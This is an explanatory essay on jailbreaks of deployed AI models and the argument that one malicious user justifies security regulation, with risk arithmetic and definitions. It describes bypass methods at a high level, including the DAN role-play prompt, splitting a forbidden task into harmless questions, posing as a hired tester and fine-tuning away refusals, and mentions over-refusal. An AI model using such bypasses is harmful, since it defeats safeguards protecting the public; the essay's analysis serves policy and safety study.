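# Jailbreaks of deployed AI systems and the single-offender argument for security regulation

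## How deployed AI models are made to refuse harmful requests

Companies that offer AI models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, and add further protections around them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards and obtains behaviour they are meant to prevent. Jailbreaks have become a matter for lawmakers because some people fear that, if very many people can use a highly capable model, one malicious user who gets past the safeguards could cause serious harm. They argue that governments should therefore regulate how well developers protect their models and who may use them.

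In late 2026, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It adds that safeguards keep ordinary users from simply asking for such an attack.

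### From text predictor to assistant

A language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. Given the start of a sentence, it produces a likely next fragment, then another, until it has produced a paragraph or a working piece of software. Nobody writes the rules for doing this. The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. During training, the network makes a prediction, and an algorithm compares it with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

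This first stage, pre-training, uses most of the computing. It occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. The resulting base model has learned a good deal of chemistry, law and programming, but it has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since many web pages are lists of questions. It continues a dangerous request as it would any other text. Pre-trained models have broad capabilities and no built-in safety protocols, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

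Developers therefore train the model a second time. This post-training teaches the model, among other things, to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests. The part that teaches refusal is called safety training, and developers usually combine several methods for it. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to reproduce example exchanges, some of which pair a dangerous request with a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces more than one reply to the same prompt, a person marks which is better, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make replies like the preferred one more likely. Human marking is hard to scale up, so developers also have AI systems mark replies against a written set of principles. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its version Constitutional AI.

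### Refusal as a learned tendency

Training makes a model likely to refuse prompts that resemble the harmful requests in its training examples, but nothing guarantees that it will refuse a harmful prompt that looks different. The model itself contains no rule such as "if the request concerns explosives, decline," though the product around it may well include rules of that sort.

*Explained*, Kumari's November 2026 newspaper guide to jailbreaks, cites Microsoft for the point that models' outputs vary, so a prompt that fails to get past a safeguard once may succeed when someone repeats or modifies it. Bengio and colleagues report that chatbots are more likely to act harmfully in languages that were rare in their training data. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can adjust how readily it refuses, making it refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as a possible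 risk.

The strongest evidence that safety training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge intact comes from retraining. According to the Frontier Model Forum, retraining a model on a few dozen harmful question-and-answer pairs is sometimes enough to undo its safety training. So few examples could hardly restore knowledge that had been erased. Instead, they remove the model's tendency to refuse.

When developers patch one weakness after another, the model may also start to refuse harmless requests, such as legitimate medical questions, a fault known as over-refusal. Developers therefore track how often a model refuses harmless requests as well as how often it answers harmful ones. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, while still responding harmlessly to most single-message harmful requests.

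### Weapons, cyberattacks and dual use

Two kinds of misuse dominate the debate about regulation: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and cyberattacks, which are malicious attempts to get into a computer system, for example to steal or destroy information. Google, Amazon and Microsoft list both in their plans for managing the risks of their most capable models. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

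Harmful requests are hard to separate from harmless ones when they seek dual-use knowledge, which serves both harmless and harmful purposes. A programmer who maintains an online shop might ask a model to look for a security flaw in the shop's code in order to repair it. A thief could send the identical request in order to break in, and the model could not tell the two apart from the wording. OpenAI acknowledged in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published in August 2026, that the advances that strengthen cyberdefence can also enable attacks at unprecedented speed and scale.

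Developers rely on rough signs of intent. The safeguards on Claude Opus 5 let any user search for vulnerabilities in source code, the version of a program that humans write and read. They block the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that a computer runs, because Anthropic judges that attackers use that technique more often than defenders do. The distinction is sensible, but it is based on how people use the technique on average. Some security researchers study binaries for honest reasons, and attackers can search the large amount of source code that is public.

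Dual use also explains why developers rely on refusal rather than removing all dangerous material from the training data. They do filter some of it, but the biology that lets a model help with vaccines overlaps with the biology that might help someone modify a pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all such content would severely degrade models for scientific, medical and security work. Filtering can also fail because a model may assemble a dangerous capability from sources that each look harmless. Researchers have tried to suppress specific knowledge after training, a technique called unlearning, but a modest amount of further training may restore it. Developers therefore end up with models that can produce material they don't want every user to have.

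### The model and the system around it

When people say that ChatGPT refused a request, they are describing a system that contains models. Bengio and colleagues classify GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Developers apply safety training to the model and build the other safeguards into the system.

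The layer closest to the model is the system prompt, a block of instructions that the company places before the user's input. It changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. In June 2026 Anthropic found that its new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm and needed improvement in some areas of child safety. The company largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service. Customers who build other products on the same models with different system prompts do not automatically get that fix.

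Developers also use classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read inputs, outputs or internal signals and block content they classify as harmful. Companies monitor usage for patterns of abuse over time. User accounts let them check identities and suspend abusers. Accounts also make it possible to loosen restrictions for some users. For example, a developer might give verified medical researchers a version that discusses pathogens more freely. In September 2026, OpenAI described its protection against cyber abuse as a stack of trained refusals, classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported that the quality of safeguards varied widely among four leading models it had tested under the same conditions.

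Two products may therefore have nearly the same abilities but differ in what they allow. Claude Fable 5 performs much like Claude Mythos 5 until one of Fable's safeguards triggers, and then Claude Opus 4.8 takes over the response. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early company data showing no such handover in more than 95% of Fable sessions.

Developers can also switch off the outer layers, and sometimes do so for testing. OpenAI's production safeguards were off during an incident in its own tests that involved Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Based on its own later tests, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the incident. Readers can learn little from a report of what "the model" did unless they know which safeguards were running.

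### Models that anyone can download

The outer layers work only while the company runs the model on computers it controls. The developer of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models or OpenAI's gpt-oss, publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. The downloaded model includes any safety training it has had, because that training is in the weights. But the developer can't monitor people's copies for abuse or suspend their accounts, and users can leave out any classifier supplied with the model.

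Safety training is also easier to remove from a model whose weights have been released. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model on harmful examples, without needing a clever prompt. This is not strictly a jailbreak, but it is at least as useful to an offender because the change persists. The developer also cannot recall the weights. Hosting platforms can delete their copies, which deters many casual users, but a motivated person can look for a copy elsewhere.

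Publishing weights has benefits. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and open weights let people without that money study and adapt one, for instance to a minority language. Users with sensitive data can keep it on their own machines. The case for filtering training data is stronger for open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences developers add after training, though it may reduce useful abilities. OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models adversarially and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

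How much a closed model's safeguards matter depends on how capable open-weight models, which people can download, are. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If so, a closed model's safeguards delay access to similar abilities by months, unless the developers of open-weight models find a way to withhold the dangerous abilities.

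### Red-teaming and uplift

Developers look for weaknesses in their safeguards by red-teaming, which means authorising staff or outsiders to try to break the system and report how they did it. Developers then train the next version of the model to refuse the attacks that worked. Bengio and colleagues mention one crowd-sourced effort that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. They call the process a game of cat and mouse, because developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it.

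A successful red-team attack proves that the system will answer, but not that the answer would help anyone do harm. Uplift is how much more an offender can do with the model than with the other tools and information available. An uplift study gives one group a task and access to a model, gives a comparable group the same task with, say, only the internet, and compares the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with the internet alone and 35 of 100 complete it when they also have a model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. This result depends on the baseline as much as on the model. The same 35 successes would look far more alarming if the comparison group had only a textbook and 5 of its 100 members succeeded.

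Researchers cannot run the most direct study, in which volunteers would try to make a biological weapon, because it could violate national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention and its published results might help an attacker. They instead use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps and test what a model can explain, and then have to judge how far success on these tests would carry over to a real weapon.

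## The argument that one malicious user is enough

Writers put the single-offender argument in different ways, but most versions rely on the same five premises.

1. Motive: among the people who can use a highly capable model, at least one wants to cause serious harm and would try.
2. Bypass: that person can get past the model's safeguards.
3. Uplift: with the model's help, that person can do considerably more than with the other tools and information available.
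4. Barriers: nothing else stops the harm, whether scarce materials, the offender's own mistakes or the police.
5. Remedy: rules on how well developers protect their models, and on who may use them, would lower the risk at an acceptable cost.

The conclusion is that governments should make such rules.

If any premise is false, the argument fails, but what a government should do instead depends on which one. If nobody has the motive, nobody would use even an unprotected model for serious harm. If nobody can bypass the safeguards, developers are already doing enough, and a law could at most stop them from dropping those safeguards. If the model provides no uplift, the offender could have managed as well with a search engine and a textbook, so restricting the model burdens honest users for no benefit. If other barriers hold, the offender gets good instructions and still fails, perhaps because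 a supplier refuses an order, and the government should maintain those barriers. If the remedy doesn't work, the danger is real but the rule doesn't reduce it, for instance because offenders move to a model that the rule doesn't cover. In that case, money might do more good if spent on vaccines or software repair.

Bypass and remedy are compatible once bypass is treated as a matter of how many offenders succeed, so the argument needs some arithmetic as well as a list of premises. Without that count, the two seem to contradict each other, because there seems little point in a law that demands safeguards if a determined person can beat any of them.

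### How the argument developed

The worry is older than chatbots. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in Wired magazine, compared the weapons of the twentieth century with the technologies its author expected in the twenty-first. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, pointed out that building a nuclear weapon had required closely guarded information and raw materials that were practically unobtainable, and that chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to be large. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to require only knowledge, not big facilities or rare materials, and called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He also worried that, unlike a bomb, which goes off once, the products of these technologies could copy themselves.

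Joy was partly responding to a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. He remarked that we were lucky Kaczynski was not a molecular biologist. This remark already contains much of the later argument. Kaczynski had the motive for murder, and the kind of expertise he had limited how many people he killed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) with a thought experiment he called "easy nukes". Real atomic bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew bombs would be hard to make until the physics was done. In the thought experiment, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A government might ban nuclear physics, but students would work out why, and scientists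 abroad would make the same discovery. It might confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Bostrom expected many cities to be destroyed in this world, and his optimistic version involves constant surveillance and on-the-spot executions.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. In the present arrangement, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", states cannot police people closely enough to prevent nearly all serious crimes, there is no reliable way to settle global problems when vital national interests are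 at stake, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He thinks it almost follows from the law of large numbers that somebody would use an easy nuke. There is some small chance that ideology, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity would lead any randomly chosen person to use one, so if enough people have the means, some of them will.

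The number of attackers needed depends on the weapon. In "easy nukes", one person destroys one city, and civilisation falls only because hundreds of people do the same. Bostrom also describes two cases in which the weapon is harder to make. In the first, five semi-skilled people must work for a year to build a single small nuclear device, and most cities would probably escape. In the second, the same effort produces a biological agent that kills billions from one release, and civilisation probably ends within a few years. A single success is enough only in the biological case. The claim that one malicious user is enough therefore depends partly on what the user can get hold of, and it is most plausible for weapons that spread by themselves.

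Bostrom called the hypothesis an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it was false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

### Who gains the ability

The argument applies only indirectly to chatbots, which might increase the number of people who could make a weapon. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) wrote in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that when many actors can use a powerful technology, "it only takes one individual to cause significant devastation". They cited an estimate that 30,000 people had the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They argued that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the necessary skills and access, so AI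 assistants that increased this number by orders of magnitude would increase the risk by the same factor.

Proportionality is a strong assumption, because it supposes that the people who gain the ability from AI are exactly as likely to use it for murder as the scientists who already have it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a reason to expect worse in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that ability and motive have tended to exclude each other. Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a great deal to lose. Someone who wants to kill at random usually lacks the skill and the patience. A model that could guide anybody through the work would give the second person the ability of the first, removing the protection that came from ability and motive rarely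 occurring in the same person.

If Amodei is right, the risk grows faster than the number of capable people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI doubles that number from 30,000 to 60,000 and that each newcomer is ten times as likely to attack as each of the original scientists. The risk would rise elevenfold, whereas it would only double if it grew in proportion to the number of people.

Amodei also raised what he considered the best objection to his view, that few violent people may want to use biological weapons. An attack would take months to prepare even with a model's help, might infect the attacker, and would be hard to aim at chosen victims. He found this protection flimsy because motives change and ideologically driven terrorists can be patient. Still, he thought an attack was unlikely to happen the moment it became widely possible. His claim is that a small yearly chance adds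 up across millions of people and a few years, so its strength depends on how small that chance is.

These writers agree more about the danger than about the remedy. Bostrom concluded that a general defence against inventions like easy nukes would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, though he also listed narrower measures for biology, such as background checks on some laboratory staff and a few closely monitored companies to supply synthetic DNA. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside wanted restricted access to the most dangerous models and legal liability for their developers. Amodei would start with transparency rules and add narrow laws as the evidence gets stronger. He accepts that users can jailbreak any model, and says Anthropic therefore also runs classifiers to block answers about biological weapons. These account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models, and Amodei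 worries that competitors will remove theirs to save money. Nothing forbade this in January 2026. The incentive he describes is real, but he also has an interest in a law, because it would impose on his rivals a cost that Anthropic already pays.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, replying to Bostrom, proposed addressing the motive instead, by shrinking the apocalyptic residual through deradicalisation. He also proposed mapping in advance where the dangerous technologies lie. So people can accept the first four premises and still want anything from a disclosure law to a worldwide police system, and most of the political disagreement is about the fifth premise.

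### Well-meaning actors and states

The unilateralist's curse is a different problem from that of one malicious user, but the mathematics is nearly the same, and people easily confuse the two. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which everybody wants the common good and any member can act alone. In one of its examples, scientists have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most think the finding is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

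In their model, each agent estimates the value of an action with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic agent determines whether the action happens. Suppose the action is harmful, with a value of −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One agent acting alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, and it keeps rising as more agents are added, even if they all mean well.

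They propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, for example by sharing information, holding a vote or demanding stronger evidence before they proceed. This can work because the agents care about getting the answer right, but it will not stop a person who wants to cause a massacre. Both problems can arise with a single AI model. A company that publishes the weights of a dangerous model because it sincerely overestimates the benefits is an example of the unilateralist's curse, and a stranger who then downloads the model to plan an attack is the single offender. Regulation can rely on good faith from the company but not from the stranger.

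States are also a separate worry. There are few of them, other states know where they are, and their leaders usually have a lot to lose. Bostrom put them in another category, in which powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an ordinary incentive to do so, such as fear that a rival will strike first. He observed that it would not be very alarming for a handful of actors to be able to launch a nuclear first strike if only one in a million such actors would choose to. The danger from so few actors comes from incentives that would move a normal government, whereas rare and strange motives are enough when there are a billion actors.

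In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base their policy on this difference. They expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Terrorists and small pariah states are less predictable, so the paper recommends limiting their capabilities directly by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights against theft, and making AI companies detect and prevent malicious use. Amodei likewise devotes a separate section to governments that might use AI to seize power, and thinks they are probably the bigger worry. Safeguards on a public chatbot would do little to stop a government that trains its own models. Even if every premise of the single-offender argument holds, it supports rules against misuse by individuals and small groups but does not address the danger from states.

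### The arithmetic of many users

Let p be the chance that one user carries out a serious attack in a given year. The chance that this user does not is 1 − p. If there are N users and each acts independently, the chance that none of them attacks is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one attack is what remains:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is very small, the result depends mostly on the expected number of attacks, N × p.

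- A model has one billion users.
- One in ten million is bent on mass harm, which makes 100 people.
- Of those, 5% can get past the safeguards, which leaves 5.
- Of those, 1% can finish the job, which gives 0.05 expected attacks a year.

In this example, p is 5 in 100 billion and P is about 4.9%. The billion ordinary users don't affect P, which depends only on the hundred.

If the safeguards were ten times stronger, so that 0.5% of the hundred got past them, the expected number of attacks would fall to 0.005 and the chance of at least one to about 0.5%. A red team could still truthfully report that it had beaten these safeguards, even though they had removed nine-tenths of the risk. Showing that someone can jailbreak a system establishes that a bypass exists, but the risk depends on how many malicious people find one and can use it.

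The benefit of stronger safeguards looks different when attacks are more common to begin with.

| Expected attacks a year | Chance of at least one | Expected attacks with safeguards ten times stronger | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 5 | 99.3% |

In the bottom row, the stronger safeguards prevent 45 attacks a year but barely change the chance of at least one attack. Anyone who considers only whether an attack will ever happen would therefore call them useless.

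More time raises the risk just as more users do. If the conditions in the first row held for ten years, the expected number of attacks would be 0.5 and the chance of at least one would be 39%. The stronger safeguards would reduce that chance to 4.9%.

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used similar arithmetic to estimate how long a civilisation can expect to last once many of its members can end it. He called the number of such members E and the yearly chance that any one of them does it P, which is the p of the formula above. The probability that the civilisation survives y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), and the median survival time is roughly 0.7 divided by E × P. To gauge E, he searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and found nearly 180,000 people who had been named as authors on five or more papers about genetic techniques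 over eight years. He treated them as a pool of people with relevant skills, since far fewer were engineering organisms. If 10,000 people had the means and each had a one-in-ten-million chance a year of using them, civilisation would have an even chance of lasting about 700 years, but a 1% chance of ending within the first ten. Sotos suggested planning around the ten-year figure, because E or P could rise quickly.

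Four years later, Sotos (2021) used similar sums in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* to argue that people worried too much about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. He assumed 3,000 molecular biologists, each with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of ending civilisation, which gives civilisation a median survival time of 231 years. One more such actor, human or machine, shortens that by 28 days. If there are already 30,000, the median is 23 years and one more shortens it by less than seven hours, so an extra capable actor matters less the more there already are.

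That result is for a single added actor, while the fear about chatbots is that they would add a great many, so it doesn't count against worrying about jailbreaks, even though the world already has capable biologists. In Sotos's example, going from 3,000 actors to 30,000 shortens civilisation's lifespan by 208 years. He also showed how to count actors who differ in how likely they are to attack. As long as nobody's yearly chance of attacking is above about one in ten, a person three times as likely to attack counts as three people. By that rule, a few hundred newcomers of the kind Amodei fears could outweigh many thousands of scientists.

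### Where the formula goes wrong

Users are not independent of one another, mainly because jailbreaks spread. The example treated the 5% as each offender's separate chance of getting through. If instead somebody posts a working method online in one year out of twenty and all 100 offenders can use it, while nobody gets through in the other nineteen, the expected number of attacks is still 0.05 a year. The chance of at least one attack in any given year drops to about 3.2%, because the attacks bunch together. In a year when a method is posted, though, that chance is 63%, and the chance of two or more attacks is roughly one in four. A developer who notices the method and blocks it within a day may therefore prevent most of the harm, a benefit that a yearly average would not show. Offenders also copy one another. Bostrom expected that after one attack with an easy nuke, everybody would have the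 idea in mind.

People who get past strong safeguards are also likely to be more capable than those who get past weak ones, because beating a well-protected model takes persistence and some technical skill, and so does carrying out an attack. Suppose that 4% of them could carry one out, compared with 1% of the five who get past weak safeguards. The tenfold improvement then lowers the expected number of attacks from 0.05 to 0.02, a cut of 60% rather than the 90% given by the simple formula. Safeguards still help in this case, but less than their failure rate in a test would suggest.

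A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows p. The motive figure in the example is invented, and Sotos did not measure his either. A record without attacks is only weak evidence that the rate is low. If the true rate were one attack a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of three years passing without any, and models change so much in three years that the earlier record may not apply. Uncertainty of this size also raises the estimate. Suppose the expected number of attacks is equally likely to be 0.005, 0.05 or 0.5. The middle value gives a 4.9% chance of at least one attack, but the average across the three is about 15%, nearly all of it from the highest value. Someone who is unsure by a factor of ten in each direction should therefore estimate the risk at about three times what their best guess implies. The estimate depends heavily on the highest value considered, so evidence that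 ruled that value out would be very useful.

Offenders can also choose among models. If half of the hundred could get past a competitor's safeguards, and the competitor's model were equally helpful, strengthening the first model's safeguards would stop nobody who was willing to switch. There would still be 0.5 expected attacks and a 39% chance of at least one. If the competitor's model were less helpful, so that only one in a thousand of those who got past its safeguards could complete an attack, the expected number would go back to 0.05. The greatest risk therefore comes from the model with the most dangerous combination of helpfulness and weak safeguards, which may not be the most capable model. Open-weight models make this problem pressing, and a rule that covered only the leading closed models would delay it only until the open ones caught up.

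Finally, "serious harm" covers everything from the extortion of one company to a pandemic, and the same formula is useless for the less severe harms. Suppose that one user in 100,000, or 10,000 out of a billion, would try extortion with a model's help. If 5% get past the safeguards and a tenth of those succeed, there are 50 attacks a year. This is the bottom row of the table, where at least one attack is practically certain with or without better safeguards. For crimes like this, the single-offender argument proves too much. One malicious user is enough for an extortion, but a society can live with a certain number of extortions, as it already does, so what matters is how many there are and how severe they get.

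Amodei drew a similar line. AI-led cyberattacks, some of them large, had already happened when he wrote, but he thought they were much less likely to kill people than biological attacks and that defenders had a better chance against them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that technologies favouring defenders should spread widely, while those that favour attackers and could do catastrophic harm should be restricted. They left open what to do when a technology favours attackers but the harm stays local. They judged that both engineered pathogens and attacks on critical infrastructure favour attackers, the latter because power and water systems can go for years without software repairs. By that test, "cyber" is too broad a category for a rule, because a browser that gets frequent updates and a water plant running decades-old software call for different treatment.

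### Expected harm or the worst case

Expected harm is the expected number of attacks multiplied by the damage each would do. If every attack in the invented example killed a million people, 0.05 attacks a year would mean 50,000 expected deaths a year, and stronger safeguards would reduce that to 5,000. A regulator could weigh the 45,000 expected lives saved each year against the safeguards' drawbacks, including medical work delayed when a classifier blocks an honest researcher.

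A regulator who looked only at the worst case could not make this comparison. The worst case is a million deaths under either set of safeguards, so the stronger set would seem to achieve nothing, and only withdrawing the model would count as an improvement. But withdrawal could also have bad outcomes, such as delaying a cure by years. So could the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom discusses, which a future government could turn against its citizens. If every option has a terrible worst case, the regulator cannot use this rule to choose among them.

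But expected harm depends on p, which is a guess, and multiplying it by a million also multiplies any error. One way to avoid this is to require developers to keep the probability of catastrophe below a set limit. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall that before the first atomic test, when physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. They would like the risk of losing control of advanced AI to stay near that figure. They did not propose it for misuse, and the invented example suggests that it would be hard to meet there, because the chance of an attack would have to fall by a factor of more than 16,000. Compton's limit was meant for an accident that would have ended all life. It would be absurdly strict for extortion, and for an attack that kills thousands it would probably rule out many risks that people accept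 from other technologies.

Bostrom's case for drastic measures is conditional. He wrote that even people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent occasional region-wide destruction. His hypothesis concerns technologies that make devastation "extremely likely". A 5% yearly chance of devastation makes it likely within a few decades, but leaves time to try milder rules first and see whether they work.

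For most misuse, expected harm is the better guide, if the estimate covers the whole plausible range of p. Averaging over that range already gives the pessimistic cases most of the weight, so no separate worst-case rule is needed. The exception is unrecoverable harm. A government that underestimates extortion can tighten its rules the following year, but it may not be able to do so after underestimating an engineered pandemic. This justifies stricter protection for the few capabilities that could lead to a pandemic than for the many that could lead to a theft, even where the expected losses are equal.

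## What counts as a jailbreak and how its severity is graded

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic agreed that they had, but considered the jailbreak minor. Developers and governments had no common scale for settling such a disagreement. The bypass and uplift premises both depend on such a scale, because daily jailbreaks do little damage if they only produce swearing, while a single jailbreak could be disastrous if it gave an attacker expert help.

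To count as a jailbreak, an attack must use prompts, without changing the model's weights, to obtain something a safeguard was meant to prevent. Anthropic also defines jailbreaks by their effect, as unusual ways of prompting that unblock what the company wants to prevent. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, instead defines a jailbreak as user input "intended to circumvent safety constraints", which includes failed attempts. That definition suits a benchmark, where testers run the same attacks against many models and record how many work. It would work poorly in law, because even a hopeless attempt would count as a jailbreak for the developer to report.

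### From "Do Anything Now" to paid bounties

The word "jailbreak" comes from iPhones, which owners began "jailbreaking" in 2007 to install software that Apple didn't allow. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, users were sharing prompts that told it to play a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", who had no rules to follow. When OpenAI blocked the prompts that worked, users rewrote them, and by early 2023 they were numbering the versions. Much of what people wanted from DAN was trivial, such as rude jokes, but Kumari still gives it as one of two standard examples of a jailbreak, alongside a 2024 Microsoft technique that uses a series of harmless-looking questions.

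HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a week in February 2025 when researchers, at Anthropic's invitation, tried to jailbreak a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had to get answers to CBRN questions at eight levels, ideally with one technique that worked at every level. Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts answers to a set of harmful biological questions.

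### Neighbouring problems

In a prompt injection, a third party's text hijacks the model. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page where a stranger has planted an instruction to forward the user's emails. The user is the victim here, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, tests for this indirect kind of injection by measuring how systems respond to malicious instructions hidden in outside content.

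Security engineers often group jailbreaking with prompt injection. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection, which it ranked first among the risks to language-model applications in both 2023 and 2025. The grouping makes sense to an engineer because in both cases the model follows text it should have ignored. It is less useful to a regulator, because a developer can suspend a malicious user's account, but someone who hides instructions in a web page doesn't need an account. The single-offender argument is mostly about jailbreaks rather than attacks of this second kind.

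Neither stealing a closed model's weights nor retraining an open-weight model is a jailbreak. A thief would have the model without the developer's classifiers and monitoring. Better classifiers wouldn't have prevented the theft, which is a matter of ordinary computer security.

Sometimes a model gives a harmful answer that no safeguard was meant to stop. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5 don't cover cheating in games, theft from cryptocurrency wallets, or scams that involve no malware. Separate classifiers cover some of these activities, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful. If a request falls outside every safeguard, a harmful answer to it shows a gap in the developer's policy.

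A safeguard can also fail to block a plainly worded request. MLCommons separates this kind of failure from jailbreaks by testing each system twice, once with ordinary prompts and once under attack, and comparing the safety scores. In the draft version of its benchmark, the average score of 39 text models fell by almost 20 percentage points under attack.

### Hard cases

Suppose somebody breaks a forbidden task into ten questions, each of which a student might ask, and assembles the answers. The developer didn't mean to block any of those answers individually. But Anthropic also analyses usage afterwards for patterns of misuse. A user who escapes that analysis by spreading the questions out has got past a safeguard, so the series is a jailbreak even though no single question would be. If a developer only checks messages one at a time and has no rule about combinations, every safeguard has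 worked as designed, and the flaw is a gap in the design. That gap may be just as dangerous as a jailbreak, and it is harder to report because no single message breaks a rule.

A thief who gets Fable 5 to find a vulnerability that other widely available models can already find hasn't jailbroken it, because Anthropic wants the model to help people with such requests. But Fable's classifiers are supposed to block the development of working exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. They are supposed to do this for everybody, including the professionals whom companies hire to test their defences, until Anthropic has a better way of limiting exploit development to people it trusts. A thief who gets an exploit by posing as a hired tester has therefore jailbroken the model. If Anthropic had allowed verified testers to develop exploits and the thief had borrowed a tester's account,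 the failure would be in the account check, and the thief would not have needed a special prompt.

A bypass that yields only what a search engine gives is still a jailbreak, because a safeguard should have blocked the answer and didn't, but it isn't a serious one. Information that is available elsewhere can still take a good deal of effort to gather, though. The Center for Internet Security's *CIS Report Warns* (2026) describes tests in which jailbreaks drew detailed guidance on planning physical attacks from three well-known AI platforms. Much of the information was available from open sources, but the models organised and clarified material that had previously required hours of specialised research. Saving a few hours gives a determined attacker little uplift, but it may matter more for somebody who would otherwise have given up.

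Getting Claude to reveal its system prompt doesn't count as a jailbreak, since Anthropic publishes these prompts and doesn't try to stop the model from repeating them. If another company trained its model to keep the system prompt secret, the same trick would be a jailbreak, though no more dangerous to the public.

The definition therefore depends on what each developer has decided to prevent. A regulator who only counted jailbreaks would reward companies for forbidding very little, because a company that forbids a lot will have more jailbreaks, many of them trivial.

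### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) includes a diagram that sorts requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful ones. Looking for security vulnerabilities is ambiguous because a defender might do it, while building a chain of exploits is harmful. The classifiers block both kinds, as well as a safety margin made up of the benign requests closest to the ambiguous ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

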